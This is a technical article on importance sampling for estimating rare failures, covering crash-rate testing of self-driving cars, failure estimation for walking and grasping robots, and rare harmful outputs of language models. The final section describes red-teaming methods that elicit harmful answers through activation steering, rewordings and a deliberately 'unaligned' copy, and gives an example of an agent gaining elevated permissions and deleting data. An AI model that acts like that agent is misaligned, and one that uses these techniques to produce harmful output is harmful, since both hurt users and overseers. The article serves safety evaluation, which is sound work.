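The stand-in combines two standard models from traffic engineering. The Intelligent Driver Model sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the car ahead, and MOBIL determines when the car changes lanes. Feng and colleagues made the lane changes partly random to allow for uncertainty about the tested car. For one car following another, they used reinforcement learning to calculate the crash probabilities in advance, which took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. For other situations, the simulator calculates one step ahead and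 averages over the two cars' possible actions.

Suppose the vehicle ahead of the tested car can brake hard, brake moderately or do something harmless, and ε is 0.5.

| Manoeuvre | Natural probability | Predicted crash chance | Criticality | Probability in NADE | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes hard | 0.1% | 20% | 0.0002 | 40% | 0.0025 |
| Brakes moderately | 1% | 0.5% | 0.00005 | 10.5% | 0.095 |
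| Anything else | 98.9% | 0 | 0 | 49.5% | 2 |

Hard braking becomes 400 times as common, so a crash that follows it is weighted by 1/400. The criticality-based part of the mixture is the ideal step-by-step proposal that Corso, Kim and colleagues describe, except that it uses the stand-in's crash probability instead of the tested car's.

The weight of a whole drive is the product of the weights at its critical moments, because P and the proposal are identical everywhere else. In the simulations, the eight vehicles nearest the tested car made between 350 and 380 manoeuvres per mile, and NADE altered five to seven of them. A test drive of 400 metres therefore contains one or two altered manoeuvres. Feng and colleagues prove that the variance depends on how well the proposal fits the altered manoeuvres and on a term for how much the unaltered ones affect the chance of a crash. They expect that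 term to be small because most crashes involve few vehicles. In 2018, crashes involving one or two vehicles accounted for 91.5% of fatal traffic injuries in the United States.

### Results for two simulated cars

Feng and colleagues tested two simulated cars. One followed the Intelligent Driver Model and MOBIL, like the stand-in, and the other had learned to drive by deep reinforcement learning. They counted the 400-metre drives needed to bring the 90% confidence interval within 30% of the estimate. Plain Monte Carlo needs about 30 crashes to reach this precision.

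| | Car driving by the stand-in's models | Car trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per crash | 513,000 | 1.54 million |
| Drives, plain Monte Carlo | 43.9 million | 141 million |
| Drives, NADE | 87,400 | 23,200 |
| Speed-up | about 500 | about 6,000 |
| Drives, NADE, average of ten repeats with ε = 0.1 | 185,000 | 9,400 |
| The same with ε = 0.3 | 152,000 | 2,270 |
| The same with ε = 0.5 | 114,000 | 6,010 |

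For the second car, the repeated tests imply a speed-up of between 15,000 and 62,000, well above the 6,000 that the paper reports in its main results, so the speed-up for this car is uncertain by about a factor of ten. Part of this spread may arise because each series of tests stops once the interval calculated from its own crashes is narrow enough, and a series that has not yet included a heavily weighted crash looks more precise than it is.

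The crashes had very unequal weights. In NADE, the second car crashed in 4.6% of drives, so 23,200 drives would contain over 1,000 crashes. With equal weights, about 30 crashes, or 650 drives, would have given the same precision.

Feng and colleagues checked the estimates against plain Monte Carlo in the same simulated traffic, and the crash rates agreed for both cars. For the second car, they also compared the rates of five types of collision, such as rear-end collisions and sideswipes during lane changes. Two types made up nearly all the crashes, at about 1.0 and 0.6 per ten million drives, and the weighted rates for both matched those from plain Monte Carlo. But 141 million plain drives at this crash rate contain only about 23 crashes, too few to reveal a moderate bias in either type. NADE also estimated a rate of 3 in 100 billion for a third type, which never occurred in the plain drives.

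### Dense reinforcement learning

The fixed mixture in NADE suits short drives. A 25-kilometre trip would contain about 100 critical moments, and with ε at 0.5, a trip in which every vehicle behaved harmlessly could have a weight of up to 2¹⁰⁰. Long trips therefore require a more selective choice of when to endanger the car. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues train a neural network to make that choice. At each critical moment, the network sets the probability, between 0.001 and 0.999, that the most dangerous vehicle makes its most dangerous manoeuvre.

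Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this because of the curse of rarity. Dense reinforcement learning instead trains the network only on critical states, in which some manoeuvre by the surrounding vehicles would change the chance of a crash. It deletes all other states from the training data and joins the critical ones as if each followed directly from the last. If a vehicle cuts in and another blocks the car's escape 2.8 seconds later, training skips the 28 time steps in between, and the credit for the crash passes directly from the second manoeuvre to the first. Training also leaves out any episode with no critical states.

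#### Why the deleted states contribute only noise

Let π(a | s) be the probability that the network chooses action a in state s, and G(s, a) the expected reward after that choice. A standard training method adjusts the network's parameters by an amount that averages, for each visit to s,

Σ π(a | s) · G(s, a) · ∇π(a | s)/π(a | s),

where the sum runs over all actions and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. In an uncritical state, G(s, a) is the same number v(s) for every action, so the sum becomes

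v(s) · Σ ∇π(a | s) = v(s) · ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their total has no gradient. A single visit to the state still produces a non-zero adjustment, because it tests only one action and gives only a noisy estimate of the reward. Deleting uncritical states therefore leaves the average adjustment unchanged and removes the noise they add. If the noise is about equally large in every state, the variance is multiplied by the fraction of states that are critical. Feng and colleagues consider this assumption valid early in training, when the network's values are still random.

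They tested the idea on a search for failures in which the network controlled the eight vehicles nearest the self-driving car and was rewarded for every crash. Deleting uncritical states removed 99.3% of the time steps, which by this argument reduces the variance about 140-fold. The network learned to cause crashes from the remaining time steps, while the same algorithm made no progress when trained on all the data.

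The simulator can't identify uncritical states exactly, so it uses the criticality measure, which is meant to overestimate the chance of a crash within a short period such as one second. If the measure rates a dangerous state as uncritical, the network never learns to exploit that state. The weighted crash rate is still unbiased, but crashes from that state stay as rare as they are in ordinary traffic.

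#### Rewarding the network for a precise estimate

For risk estimation, Feng and colleagues reward the network for making the average of (wc)² small, where c is 1 for a crash and w is the drive's weight. The training drives come from a separate, fixed policy that makes the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time. If w′ is the weight of a drive under that policy, the reward is

−c · w · w′.

Averaged over the training drives, this equals the negative of the average of (wc)² under the network's own proposal, so the proposal with the lowest variance has the highest average reward.

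The fixed policy was essential to getting a crash-rate estimate that matched plain Monte Carlo. In another version, the network gathered its own training data, and the finished environment underestimated the crash rate even though crashes became much more frequent during training. Once such a network stops causing certain crashes, they no longer appear in its data, so it receives no penalty for missing them. It can even increase its reward by avoiding crashes that would carry large weights.

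### From simulation to the test track

The next table shows how many drives each method needed for the same precision as in the 2021 study.

| Test | Plain Monte Carlo | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 4 km | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
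| Simulated roundabout | 8.91 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 |

For the 400-metre drive, Feng and colleagues compared 3.15 million drives in the trained traffic with 234 million in ordinary simulated traffic. The car crashed in 0.32% of the drives in trained traffic and in 1.58 out of every ten million ordinary drives. After weighting, the crash rates, types of crash, speeds at impact and several measures of near misses agreed. This is stronger evidence than the 2021 study provided, but the ordinary drives included only about 37 crashes. The crash rate estimated from them has a relative standard error of 16%, so the comparison could miss a bias of that size.

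The speed-ups exclude the drives used to train the traffic. Each round of training collected 60,000 time steps on 500 processors. If those were all critical steps, as the method implies, the simulator had to run about 27 million steps to find them. That is about 200,000 drives of 400 metres, more than twice as many as the test itself needed. But a tester can use the same trained traffic to test several cars. Traffic trained with one driving model also gave an accurate crash rate for a second, without retraining and about 1,000 times as fast as plain Monte Carlo.

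For the track tests, Feng and colleagues used a Lincoln sedan running Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. The car drove on a real road, but the other vehicles existed only in a simulator that tracked its movements. To reach the stated precision in 156 drives, the car must have hit virtual vehicles in at least one drive in six. This minimum assumes that every crash had the same weight, and it would be higher if the weights varied.

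The speed-up was much larger on the tracks mainly because the traffic model was simpler. With the traffic model from the simulations, the highway test would still have taken around 10,000 laps, too many for a university group. Feng and colleagues therefore had the background vehicles follow randomised versions of two simpler models, the Intelligent Driver Model and MOBIL. Plain Monte Carlo would need roughly as many laps with either kind of traffic, so nearly all of the extra hundredfold gain came from the simplification. Nobody could check the result by plain testing on the track, which would take 25 million laps of a four-kilometre circuit, or 100 million kilometres.

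The simulator also sent the positions of the virtual vehicles to the car by radio, so the car did not have to detect them with its cameras or laser scanner. The estimate therefore covers mistakes in planning and control but not failures to detect other vehicles.

### When the stand-in drives unlike the tested car

A poor stand-in does not bias the estimate, but it affects how much testing is needed. If the stand-in crashes where the tested car copes, the test wastes drives on harmless situations. It is worse if the stand-in copes with a manoeuvre that makes the tested car crash, because NADE then gives that manoeuvre no extra probability. At a critical moment with ε at 0.5, the altered vehicle makes the manoeuvre half as often as in ordinary traffic. At a moment that NADE rates as safe based on the stand-in, every vehicle behaves naturally, and the crash is as rare as under plain Monte Carlo.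 As with the missed region B, a test of ordinary length would then probably give too low a crash rate and a misleadingly narrow confidence interval.

The 2021 results show no harm from a mismatch between the stand-in and the car being tested, since the speed-up was larger for the car trained by reinforcement learning than for the one that drove by the stand-in's own models. But both cars had the same set of manoeuvres and were given the exact position of every vehicle. A real car can differ from the stand-in in many ways that the simulation left out, such as having a camera blinded by low sun. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation does not test perception.

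Their main safeguard is to mix in a share ε of natural behaviour (a defensive mixture), but this does little to find crashes that the stand-in misses. They also suggest building the stand-in from test results for earlier versions of the car, which would make the method similar to the continuation approach. A tester could also update the stand-in during the test, since even a drive without a crash shows how the car reacts when another vehicle cuts in. The estimate stays unbiased if each batch of drives uses a proposal based only on earlier batches.

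Another standard way to reduce variance is a control variate, a related quantity whose average the tester already knows. Here it could be g, the stand-in's crash probability in the same traffic. The tester can find its average under P, written E[g], by running the stand-in cheaply in simulation. The estimate becomes

p̂ = β · E[g] + average of w(c − βg),

where β is a constant fixed in advance. The real drives then need to measure only the difference between the car and the stand-in. This saves many drives if the two crash in the same situations. It does not help with a kind of crash that the stand-in never has.

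### Using near misses to train the car

The group's 2026 paper in *Nature Communications* uses dense learning to improve the car rather than test it. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) reports that training on both crashes and near misses improved safety performance by 90% at the university's test track. In simulation, near misses happen about a thousand times as often as crashes, and the car can learn from them how to get out of danger. According to He and colleagues, the method picks out avoidable crashes and near misses, trains a specialist policy on them, and switches to that policy when the risk is high. They have since applied the same idea to robots.

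Training a driving policy and measuring its crash rate call for different situations. For training, the ideal proposal samples each situation s in proportion to P(s) times the size of its gradient, which is how strongly the situation changes the policy. Near misses can teach the policy a lot but add nothing to the failure probability p, while unavoidable crashes count in full towards p but have no gradient, so the ideal training proposal never samples them. A tester who reused that proposal to estimate p would therefore need to apply importance weights and give unavoidable crashes some probability of being sampled.

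Training also changes which weaknesses the next test has to find. Liu describes a "seesaw problem", in which a new weakness appears elsewhere after one is fixed. Traffic designed around the old weaknesses could therefore make the retrained car look safer than it is, much as an old adversary made Sitorus and colleagues' modified ship look safer than it was. If a 90% improvement means a tenth as many crashes, checking it by plain Monte Carlo takes ten times as many drives as before.

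### How much depends on the traffic model

Each speed-up measured in simulation compares two ways of calculating the same crash rate in simulated traffic. The speed-ups hold even if that traffic is unrealistic, but their size depends on the traffic, as the hundredfold difference on the test track shows. The estimated crash rate depends much more directly on the traffic model, because the model serves as P.

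The model's accuracy is least certain for the rare manoeuvres that lead to crashes. The 2021 traffic model used 186 million data points, recorded ten times a second, and about 14,000 lane changes. If each point represents a tenth of a second of one car's driving at 30 metres per second, the data cover roughly 350,000 miles, less than the 479,000 miles that American drivers average between highway crashes, according to the same paper. Feng and colleagues checked the simulated traffic by comparing speeds and gaps between vehicles over about 20,000 kilometres, which tests normal driving but provides little evidence about the moments before a crash. The model also assumes that all vehicles choose their manoeuvres independently, but a real driver may abandon a lane change on seeing another car move into the same space.

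Real traffic can now provide a better check. Waymo bases its safety figures on more than 220 million miles without a human driver, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). Over that distance, average American drivers would have about 420 crashes, and a car ten times as safe would have about 42, enough to measure its crash rate with a relative standard error of about 15%. A developer with such a fleet could run the same software in simulated traffic and compare the two rates. Both rates would have to cover the same kinds of road and use the same definition of a crash, and Axios reports that companies still have no common standard for their data or safety claims.

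## Walking and grasping robots, 2026

In July 2026, some of the researchers behind these driving tests applied the same approach to robots. In *Self-Evolving Learning for Embodied AI with Criticality Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) used one learned model both to improve a robot's policy and to measure the improvement. Their October revision, *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, adds comparisons and analyzes uncertainty more closely. The experiments cover four sets of simulated tasks and one physical robot arm. The researchers estimated failure rates with importance sampling for the physical arm and a simulated four-legged robot, and with plain Monte Carlo for the other three sets of tasks.

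### A predictor trained on the current policy

The driving tests predicted danger with a stand-in for the tested car. He and colleagues learn it from the tested policy's own runs. For the Go2, a four-legged robot made by the company Unitree, training works in rounds:

1. Run the current policy over varied terrain and record which runs fail.
2. Train a small neural network, the criticality model, to predict failure from the robot's state and the terrain.
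3. Collect new runs in which the robot more often meets terrain that the model scores as dangerous.
4. Retrain the policy on the collected runs, choosing each run with a probability proportional to its importance weight.
5. Repeat with the improved policy.

The finished system keeps both the original policy and the retrained one, called the specialist. At each step, a gate selects the specialist if the criticality model scores any possible next piece of terrain at τ or higher. Otherwise the original policy acts.

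The Go2 fails about once in 2,800 runs, so a million simulated runs produce around 360 failures, enough that the method doesn't need weaker agents. The same number of runs with DeepMind's humanoid would have produced about nine failures.

In the training data, the last four steps of a failed run are labelled dangerous and all other steps safe. The researchers keep only one in 100 safe steps so that they don't swamp the dangerous ones. This multiplies the predicted odds of danger by about 100, so a step with a true 1% chance of being dangerous scores about 50%, and one with a 50% chance scores about 99%. The scores therefore understate how much worse the worst terrain is, which spreads the tests more evenly. This doesn't necessarily hurt, since DeepMind's square root has a similar effect. A bigger limitation is that a misstep ten steps before a fall is labelled safe.

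For testing, the terrain at each step comes from a mixture. If C(x) is the model's score for terrain x, and there are 10,000 kinds of terrain, the proposal is

Q(x) = (1 − ε) · C(x)/Σ C(x′) + ε/10,000,

where ε is the share of uniform draws. Suppose that 100 kinds of terrain score 0.5, the rest score 0.001, and ε is 0.01. The robot meets one of the dangerous kinds on 83% of such steps instead of 1%. Each dangerous draw has a weight of 0.012, and each harmless one a weight of 5.7.

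This formula depends only on the relative scores, so it can skew the terrain sharply even when every score is tiny. The driving simulator applied no skew at such moments. He and colleagues added a similar rule while collecting training data for ManiSkill, a set of simulated arm tasks, so that the simulator draws disturbances uniformly unless some score exceeds 0.5.

A run's weight is again the product of its step weights, so the uniform share caps the weight of each step but not of a whole run. He and colleagues use an unnormalised estimate, which divides the weighted failures by the number of runs rather than by the sum of the weights.

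### The Go2 quadruped

The simulated Go2 has 40 steps to reach its destination. Four numbers describe each bump or hollow in its way: distance ahead, sideways offset, radius, and height, which ranges from 10 centimetres below the ground to 10 above it. Each number can take ten values, which gives the 10,000 kinds of terrain, and the operating distribution P makes them all equally likely. The researchers chose this grid, so the failure rate applies to it, not to any real landscape. A run fails if the robot falls over, gets stuck, or hits something with its body or a thigh at more than 80 newtons of force.

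He and colleagues tested each version with 120,000 weighted runs. The last two columns show what the same number of plain runs would have given.

| Policy | Estimated failure rate | Failures expected in 120,000 plain runs | Relative standard error, plain runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.58 × 10⁻⁴ | 43 | 15% |
| Retrained on randomly collected runs, best round | 3.57 × 10⁻⁴ | 43 | 15% |
| The same method with a gate | 3.38 × 10⁻⁴ | 41 | 16% |
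| Guided training, round 3, τ = 0.8 | 2.48 × 10⁻⁴ | 30 | 18% |
| Guided training, round 6, τ = 0.8 | 2.43 × 10⁻⁴ | 29 | 19% |
| Guided training, round 6, τ = 0.5 | 1.47 × 10⁻⁴ | 18 | 24% |

The failure rate fell by 59%. About 45% of that reduction came from lowering the gate's threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 after training. The researchers chose the new threshold on separate runs, so the choice did not bias the final test.

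He and colleagues plot the 95% intervals for these rates but don't print the numbers, so it is hard to tell how much precision the weighting added. Their paired counts give a partial answer, because they ran the original policy and the final system with the same sequence of random seeds. In 681 runs the original failed and the final system succeeded, and in 335 runs the reverse happened. The original therefore failed at least 681 times, about 16 times as often as in plain testing. If all those failures had equal weights, the relative standard error would be at most 3.8%, compared with 15% for plain runs.

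However, the weights were not equal. The weighted failure rate fell by 59%, while the raw number of failures fell by at most 51%, and by less if some runs failed under both policies. The final system's failures must therefore have carried less weight on average than the original's. The gain in precision could be much smaller than 16-fold if a few heavily weighted failures make up most of either estimate.

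Plain testing was also more practical here than He and colleagues suggested in July. About 100 failures could be expected in 280,000 plain runs, but they wrote that there would be only one. With 120,000 plain runs each, the original policy and the final system would differ by about 25 failures, more than three times the standard error of the difference. Plain runs could therefore have confirmed the overall improvement on the same budget, though not the smaller changes between rounds.

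### Fifty trials on a real arm

Physical trials are much scarcer. Evaluations of robot arms often stop at 10 to 60 trials, according to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026). He et al. ran 50 trials in which an AgileX Piper arm had to pick up a banana and put it on a plate. Its policy was π0.5, a large model from the company Physical Intelligence that turns camera images and instructions into movements.

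The tester chose only the starting scene, so each trial had a single importance weight. The criticality model took eight numbers from the first camera image as input: the coordinates of the plate, the banana and the banana's two ends. It had 321 adjustable parameters, and the researchers trained it on all 99 labelled episodes. Its AUROC of 0.918 therefore measures how well it fits those episodes, and its accuracy on new scenes could be lower.

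| | Original policy | Specialist with gate |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted failure rate | 11.15% | 3.72% |
| 95% interval | 6.22% to 16.72% | 1.31% to 6.63% |
| Approximate margin from 50 plain trials | ±8.7 points | ±5.2 points |
| Plain trials for an interval as narrow as the published one | about 138 | about 195 |

For the original policy, plain sampling with 50 trials gives a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.1115 × 0.8885/50), or 8.7 percentage points, while the published interval has a half-width of 5.25 points. The number of trials needed grows with the square of the precision, so plain sampling would need (8.7/5.25)², or about 2.7, times as many trials to match the published interval. For the improved system, it would need about 3.9 times as many.

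These savings are far smaller than the thousandfold savings in simulated traffic, mainly because the arm fails often. It already fails in one trial out of nine, so even a perfect predictor could make failures only nine times as common.

Counting the 99 labelled episodes, testing a single policy with the predictor takes 149 physical runs (99 + 50), compared with 138 plain trials. The predictor is worth training only because it has other uses. He and colleagues used it to test several policies, to choose scenes for 100 new human demonstrations, and to operate the gate.

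In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) also report a modest reduction in the number of trials needed on physical arms. They vary the object's position, the table's height and the camera's viewpoint, and fit a statistical model to the scores from completed trials. They then use the model to choose the next setup based on how much its result should reduce the remaining uncertainty. With a limit of 100 trials, this typically took 20 to 40 fewer trials than random testing. They aim to map performance across all setups, not to estimate a weighted failure rate. They ran more than 700 trials for each of three tasks, so they could compare their predictions with measured results. He and colleagues had no such reference for the banana task.

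The 99 labelled episodes also may not represent the test conditions. The model classified 85.9% of them correctly, which means it made 14 mistakes. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.821, which with 14 mistakes implies that it correctly predicted 32 failures. At least 32% of the labelled episodes were therefore failures, nearly three times the weighted estimate for the original policy. Harder scenes or a less capable version of the policy could explain the difference; otherwise, the weighted estimate is far too low.

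### What an effective sample size of 12.44 means

The 50 weights have an effective sample size of 12.44. Taken literally, this would make the test as informative as about 12 plain trials, with a margin of ±17.5 points for the original policy. The published interval is less than a third as wide, which matches 138 plain trials. The formula for effective sample size cannot give a value that high because, as Elvira and colleagues point out, its result cannot exceed the number of draws, which here is 50.

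The mismatch arises because the formula does not account for which trials failed. Suppose that 40 of 50 trials each have a weight of 0.2 and the other ten each have a weight of 4.2. The effective sample size is 14, whichever trials fail. If 20 of the lightly weighted trials fail and all the heavily weighted ones succeed, the estimate is 8%, with a standard error of 1.4 points. If one heavily weighted trial also fails, the estimate rises to 16.4% and its standard error to 8.3 points, making the estimate nearly useless.

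A low effective sample size makes a self-normalised estimate less reliable than it makes an unnormalised one. For a failure probability p, Owen's formula for the best possible proposal gives a self-normalised estimate a standard error of at least 2p(1−p)/√n, which is 2.8 percentage points for 50 trials and p = 11.15%. The published interval implies a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the unnormalised estimator appears to have been slightly more precise than any self-normalised one could be.

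That precision still depends on no heavily weighted trial having failed. The weights of the improved system's failures add up to 1.86, or 3.72% of 50. The researchers set the uniform share to 10% when choosing scenes for the arm, and a test with the same share allows weights of up to 10. One more failure, in a scene with a weight of 5, would have raised the estimate by ten percentage points to 13.7%, twice the upper end of its interval.

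### One model for training, routing and testing

He and colleagues presented it in July as a convenience that the same criticality model selects training data, operates the gate and chooses test cases. But an error in the model affects all three. If the model gives a low score to a situation in which the robot often fails, the training data will contain few examples of it, the gate will leave it to the original policy, and the test will rarely include it. The estimator remains unbiased, but a typical test will miss the failure, as in the example with regions A and B.

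Repeated training makes the problem worse. Suppose the original robot fails with probability 3.6 × 10⁻⁴, of which 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ comes from situations that the model scores correctly and 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ from situations that it wrongly scores as safe. Training removes 80% of the first kind and none of the second. The true failure probability falls by two-thirds, to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, but a typical test shows a fall of 80%, to 0.6 × 10⁻⁴. The hidden failures now make up half of the total, up from a sixth, and the next round of training will again include few examples of them.

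Retraining can also create failures in situations that used to be safe, as happened with the arm. He and colleagues also retrained the original policy on demonstrations from randomly chosen scenes, which raised its weighted failure rate to 18.05%. Adding the gate brought this down to 8.53%. The gate changes the acting policy only in scenes that score below 0.15, which were eight of the 50 test scenes, so failures in those eight must have contributed at least 9.5 points, more than half of the retrained policy's total. For the specialist, the same calculation gives at least 2.3 of its 6.05 points. The predictor had learned which scenes were hard for earlier runs, but the retrained policies also failed in scenes it scored as fairly safe. The test detected these failures, but from a sample of only eight scenes.

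The published intervals cover little of this uncertainty. For the physical comparisons, He and colleagues use a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 50 trials with replacement from the 50 recorded ones and recalculates the result. A kind of failure that never occurred in the recorded trials can't appear in the resamples. They also state that their intervals treat the trained policies and the gate's thresholds as fixed. The intervals therefore leave out variation from retraining with different random seeds, refitting the predictor, choosing another threshold, or picking the best round from a training curve. Even without these sources of error, the advantage of guided over random demonstrations on the arm is uncertain. It is 4.81 points with the gate in both systems, with an interval from 0.00 to 9.90. The researchers say their results do not certify the robots as safe in uncontrolled settings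 or around people.

The three sets of simulated tasks with plain testing give better evidence that the training works, because the criticality model did not choose their test cases. On two ManiSkill tasks, in which random forces push the arm at every step, the average failure rate fell from 5.84% to 2.08%, compared with 3.27% for the best result with randomly collected data. The gains were smaller for two systems that act on camera images. On the LIBERO tasks, failures fell from 1.87% to 1.40%, and the 95% interval for the reduction runs from 0.12 to 0.82 percentage points. On RoboTwin, they fell from 14.4% to 13.3%, a net 11 fewer failures in 1,000 episodes. Chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about 5% of the time.

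If a predictor is used only to select training data, its errors can waste training but can't cause a separate test to miss failures. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026) at the robot maker ANYbotics use a network that predicts future safety costs to choose which terrain and earlier disturbances a walking robot practises on. They report the largest gains in reliability on difficult terrain and with degraded sensor readings. He and colleagues could keep their criticality model for training and the gate, and test the Go2 with plain runs or with a second predictor trained on separate data.

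## Language models and rare outputs

Most of the randomness in a language model's output comes from the way it generates text. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually draws the next one at random. The same prompt can therefore lead to a harmless answer a million times and a harmful one the next time. DeepMind's testers could not control chance events within an episode, but a tester who can read and alter a language model's token probabilities can control this random draw and calculate the exact importance weight of every output. Other failures depend mainly on the prompt, which corresponds to the initial condition of an episode.

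### Questions that a model gets wrong

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* tested three models on school maths problems made from nine templates, each with about 100,000 versions that use different names and numbers. The researchers asked each question several times and counted a failure if the majority answer was wrong. The failures clustered on particular values. In a problem about mixing sugar and water, 86% of one model's failures came from versions in which the ratio of teaspoons of sugar to cups of water ended in 1. The model tended to convert the cup into 16 teaspoons unnecessarily.

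The researchers used the cross-entropy method to learn a separate distribution for each name and number over ten rounds, based only on whether each answer was right or wrong. They then mixed these with the ordinary distribution, which supplied 10%, 30% or 50% of the draws, and calculated the weighted failure rate. In most cases they needed less than half as many questions as plain Monte Carlo for the same precision. The largest reduction was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, but no other template reached 20-fold. On a template where the same model failed 2.59% of the time and its errors were more spread out, they needed almost as many questions as plain Monte Carlo.

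These figures are for the best settings, which the researchers picked after seeing the results. They also left out settings whose 99% confidence intervals contained the true failure rate in fewer than 98 of 100 repeated tests. They could check this because they had stored many answers to each question and could draw from them a billion times. A tester who doesn't know the true rate can't make either selection, so they might save less or report too narrow an interval.

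On one template, the estimated failure rates were 0.025%, 0.033% and 0.061%, differences that an ordinary benchmark would not reveal. All three are well above the 0.001% failure rate implied by the "five nines" (99.999% accuracy) in the paper's title.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how often a random input, such as a string of Python tokens, makes a small model output a given token. The model always output its most probable token, so only the input was random. The true probabilities ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, and each method could run the model about 65,000 times. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that triggered the token, gave better estimates than extrapolating from the model's internal activations.

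A search for inputs that produce a rare output can fail even when the output's probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen hash, but all hashes are about equally likely. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that for the rarest tokens the input searches often found nothing and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had used a formula to adjust such estimates before scoring them, but they fitted it to known probabilities, which a real tester would not have.

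### Sampling from an unsafe copy

For a fixed prompt, a tester can make harmful outputs more common by altering the model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that testing one answer per prompt can miss harmful outputs. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once.

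They then made an unsafe copy of each model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. The vector is the difference between the average activations on unsafe and safe examples. If the copy generates only the start of an answer and the original model generates the rest, only the copy's tokens affect the importance weight. For probabilities down to about 10⁻⁴, the weighted estimates matched those from 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

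At that probability, 10,000 plain samples contain one harmful answer on average, so the reference estimate is very rough. Angell and colleagues also list much lower estimates, including 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to the model Phi-4. Getting 10,000 harmless answers would show only that the probability is below 3 × 10⁻⁴. The true value could be far above the estimate if the unsafe copy rarely follows the original model's most likely route to a harmful answer.

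Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer to one request was 9 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.19 with the worst of 25 rewordings. A failure probability for one exact prompt is therefore weak evidence of how often the model will fail when people phrase the same request differently.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, retested Angell and colleagues' method on Llama-3.1-8B. The average of five estimates was 31% too low for one kind of request and 44% too low for another. Plain sampling with the same number of answers would typically have been wrong by 7% to 9%. However, the copy meant to be unsafe gave harmful answers less often than the original model (2.3% compared with 2.6%, and 1.9% compared with 3.8%), so this was not a fair test of the method with a working copy.

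Liu and colleagues' own method, Weighted Ensemble, uses only the original model. It generates many outputs in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by their internal activations or by a harmfulness score. It then duplicates outputs in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting the outputs' weights to keep the estimate unbiased. For a small model that produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 outputs, the best version needed about half as many samples as plain Monte Carlo.

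Weighted Ensemble's saving is modest, but its samples remain useful if the tester later changes the definition of failure. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true probability of failure from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Estimates that reused samples from two methods with learned proposals were about 60% too low, because those proposals concentrated on the original kind of failure. The Weighted Ensemble estimates were off by 1% to 14%.

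### Iterative Unalignment

Iterative Unalignment, which Yang and colleagues introduced in September 2026, trains a copy of the tested model to produce a rare event. In the continuation approach, DeepMind's testers used failures by weaker checkpoints to choose where to start the finished agent. Iterative Unalignment instead uses the more failure-prone copy itself as the proposal distribution. The copy writes every output, and the tested model is used only to calculate how likely it would have been to write the same text. An old checkpoint could in principle replace the copy, but it would differ from the finished model in many ways unrelated to the failure, and every difference would make the importance weights more uneven.

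Yang and colleagues argue that learning a failure predictor from the model's outputs would run into the rare-event problem again. An ideal predictor would give, for any unfinished output, the probability that the event eventually occurs. Calculating this exactly requires summing over every possible continuation, and the language model GPT-2 has about 10⁴⁷ possible outputs of just ten tokens. Before the first token, this probability is the failure probability p itself. If p is 10⁻⁹, a training set of a billion ordinary outputs would contain one example of the event on average. Yang and colleagues avoid this shortage with a training signal that needs no such examples.

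#### The training objective

They call this signal a surrogate, a score that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely and is informative even for outputs where the event doesn't occur. If the event is the appearance of a certain token, the surrogate is the log-probability that the copy gives that token, averaged over positions.

For an agent that gains elevated permissions and then deletes data, one suggestion is to score only the delete command. The copy of the agent used for sampling would then also write delete commands without having the permissions, which wastes samples but doesn't make the estimate too low. A surrogate score that ignored one route to the deletion would be more harmful, because the copy might then hardly ever take that route and most estimates would leave it out.

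Training maximises the average of

S(y) − λR(y)

over outputs y written by the copy. S is the surrogate, R is a penalty for departing from the tested model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. R adds up the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence between the copy's and the tested model's token probabilities at every step. Without enough of this penalty, the copy learns a few unnatural ways of producing the event and neglects the ones that the tested model would use.

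With N samples, the relative variance of the estimate is

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r],

where r is the share of the copy's outputs that contain the event. D measures how unequal the weights of those outputs are, and is zero if they are all the same. Yang and colleagues don't use D as the penalty because the outputs that contribute most to it are ones the copy almost never writes, so a training batch usually misses them. The reverse divergence is easier to measure, though it can miss a whole kind of failure.

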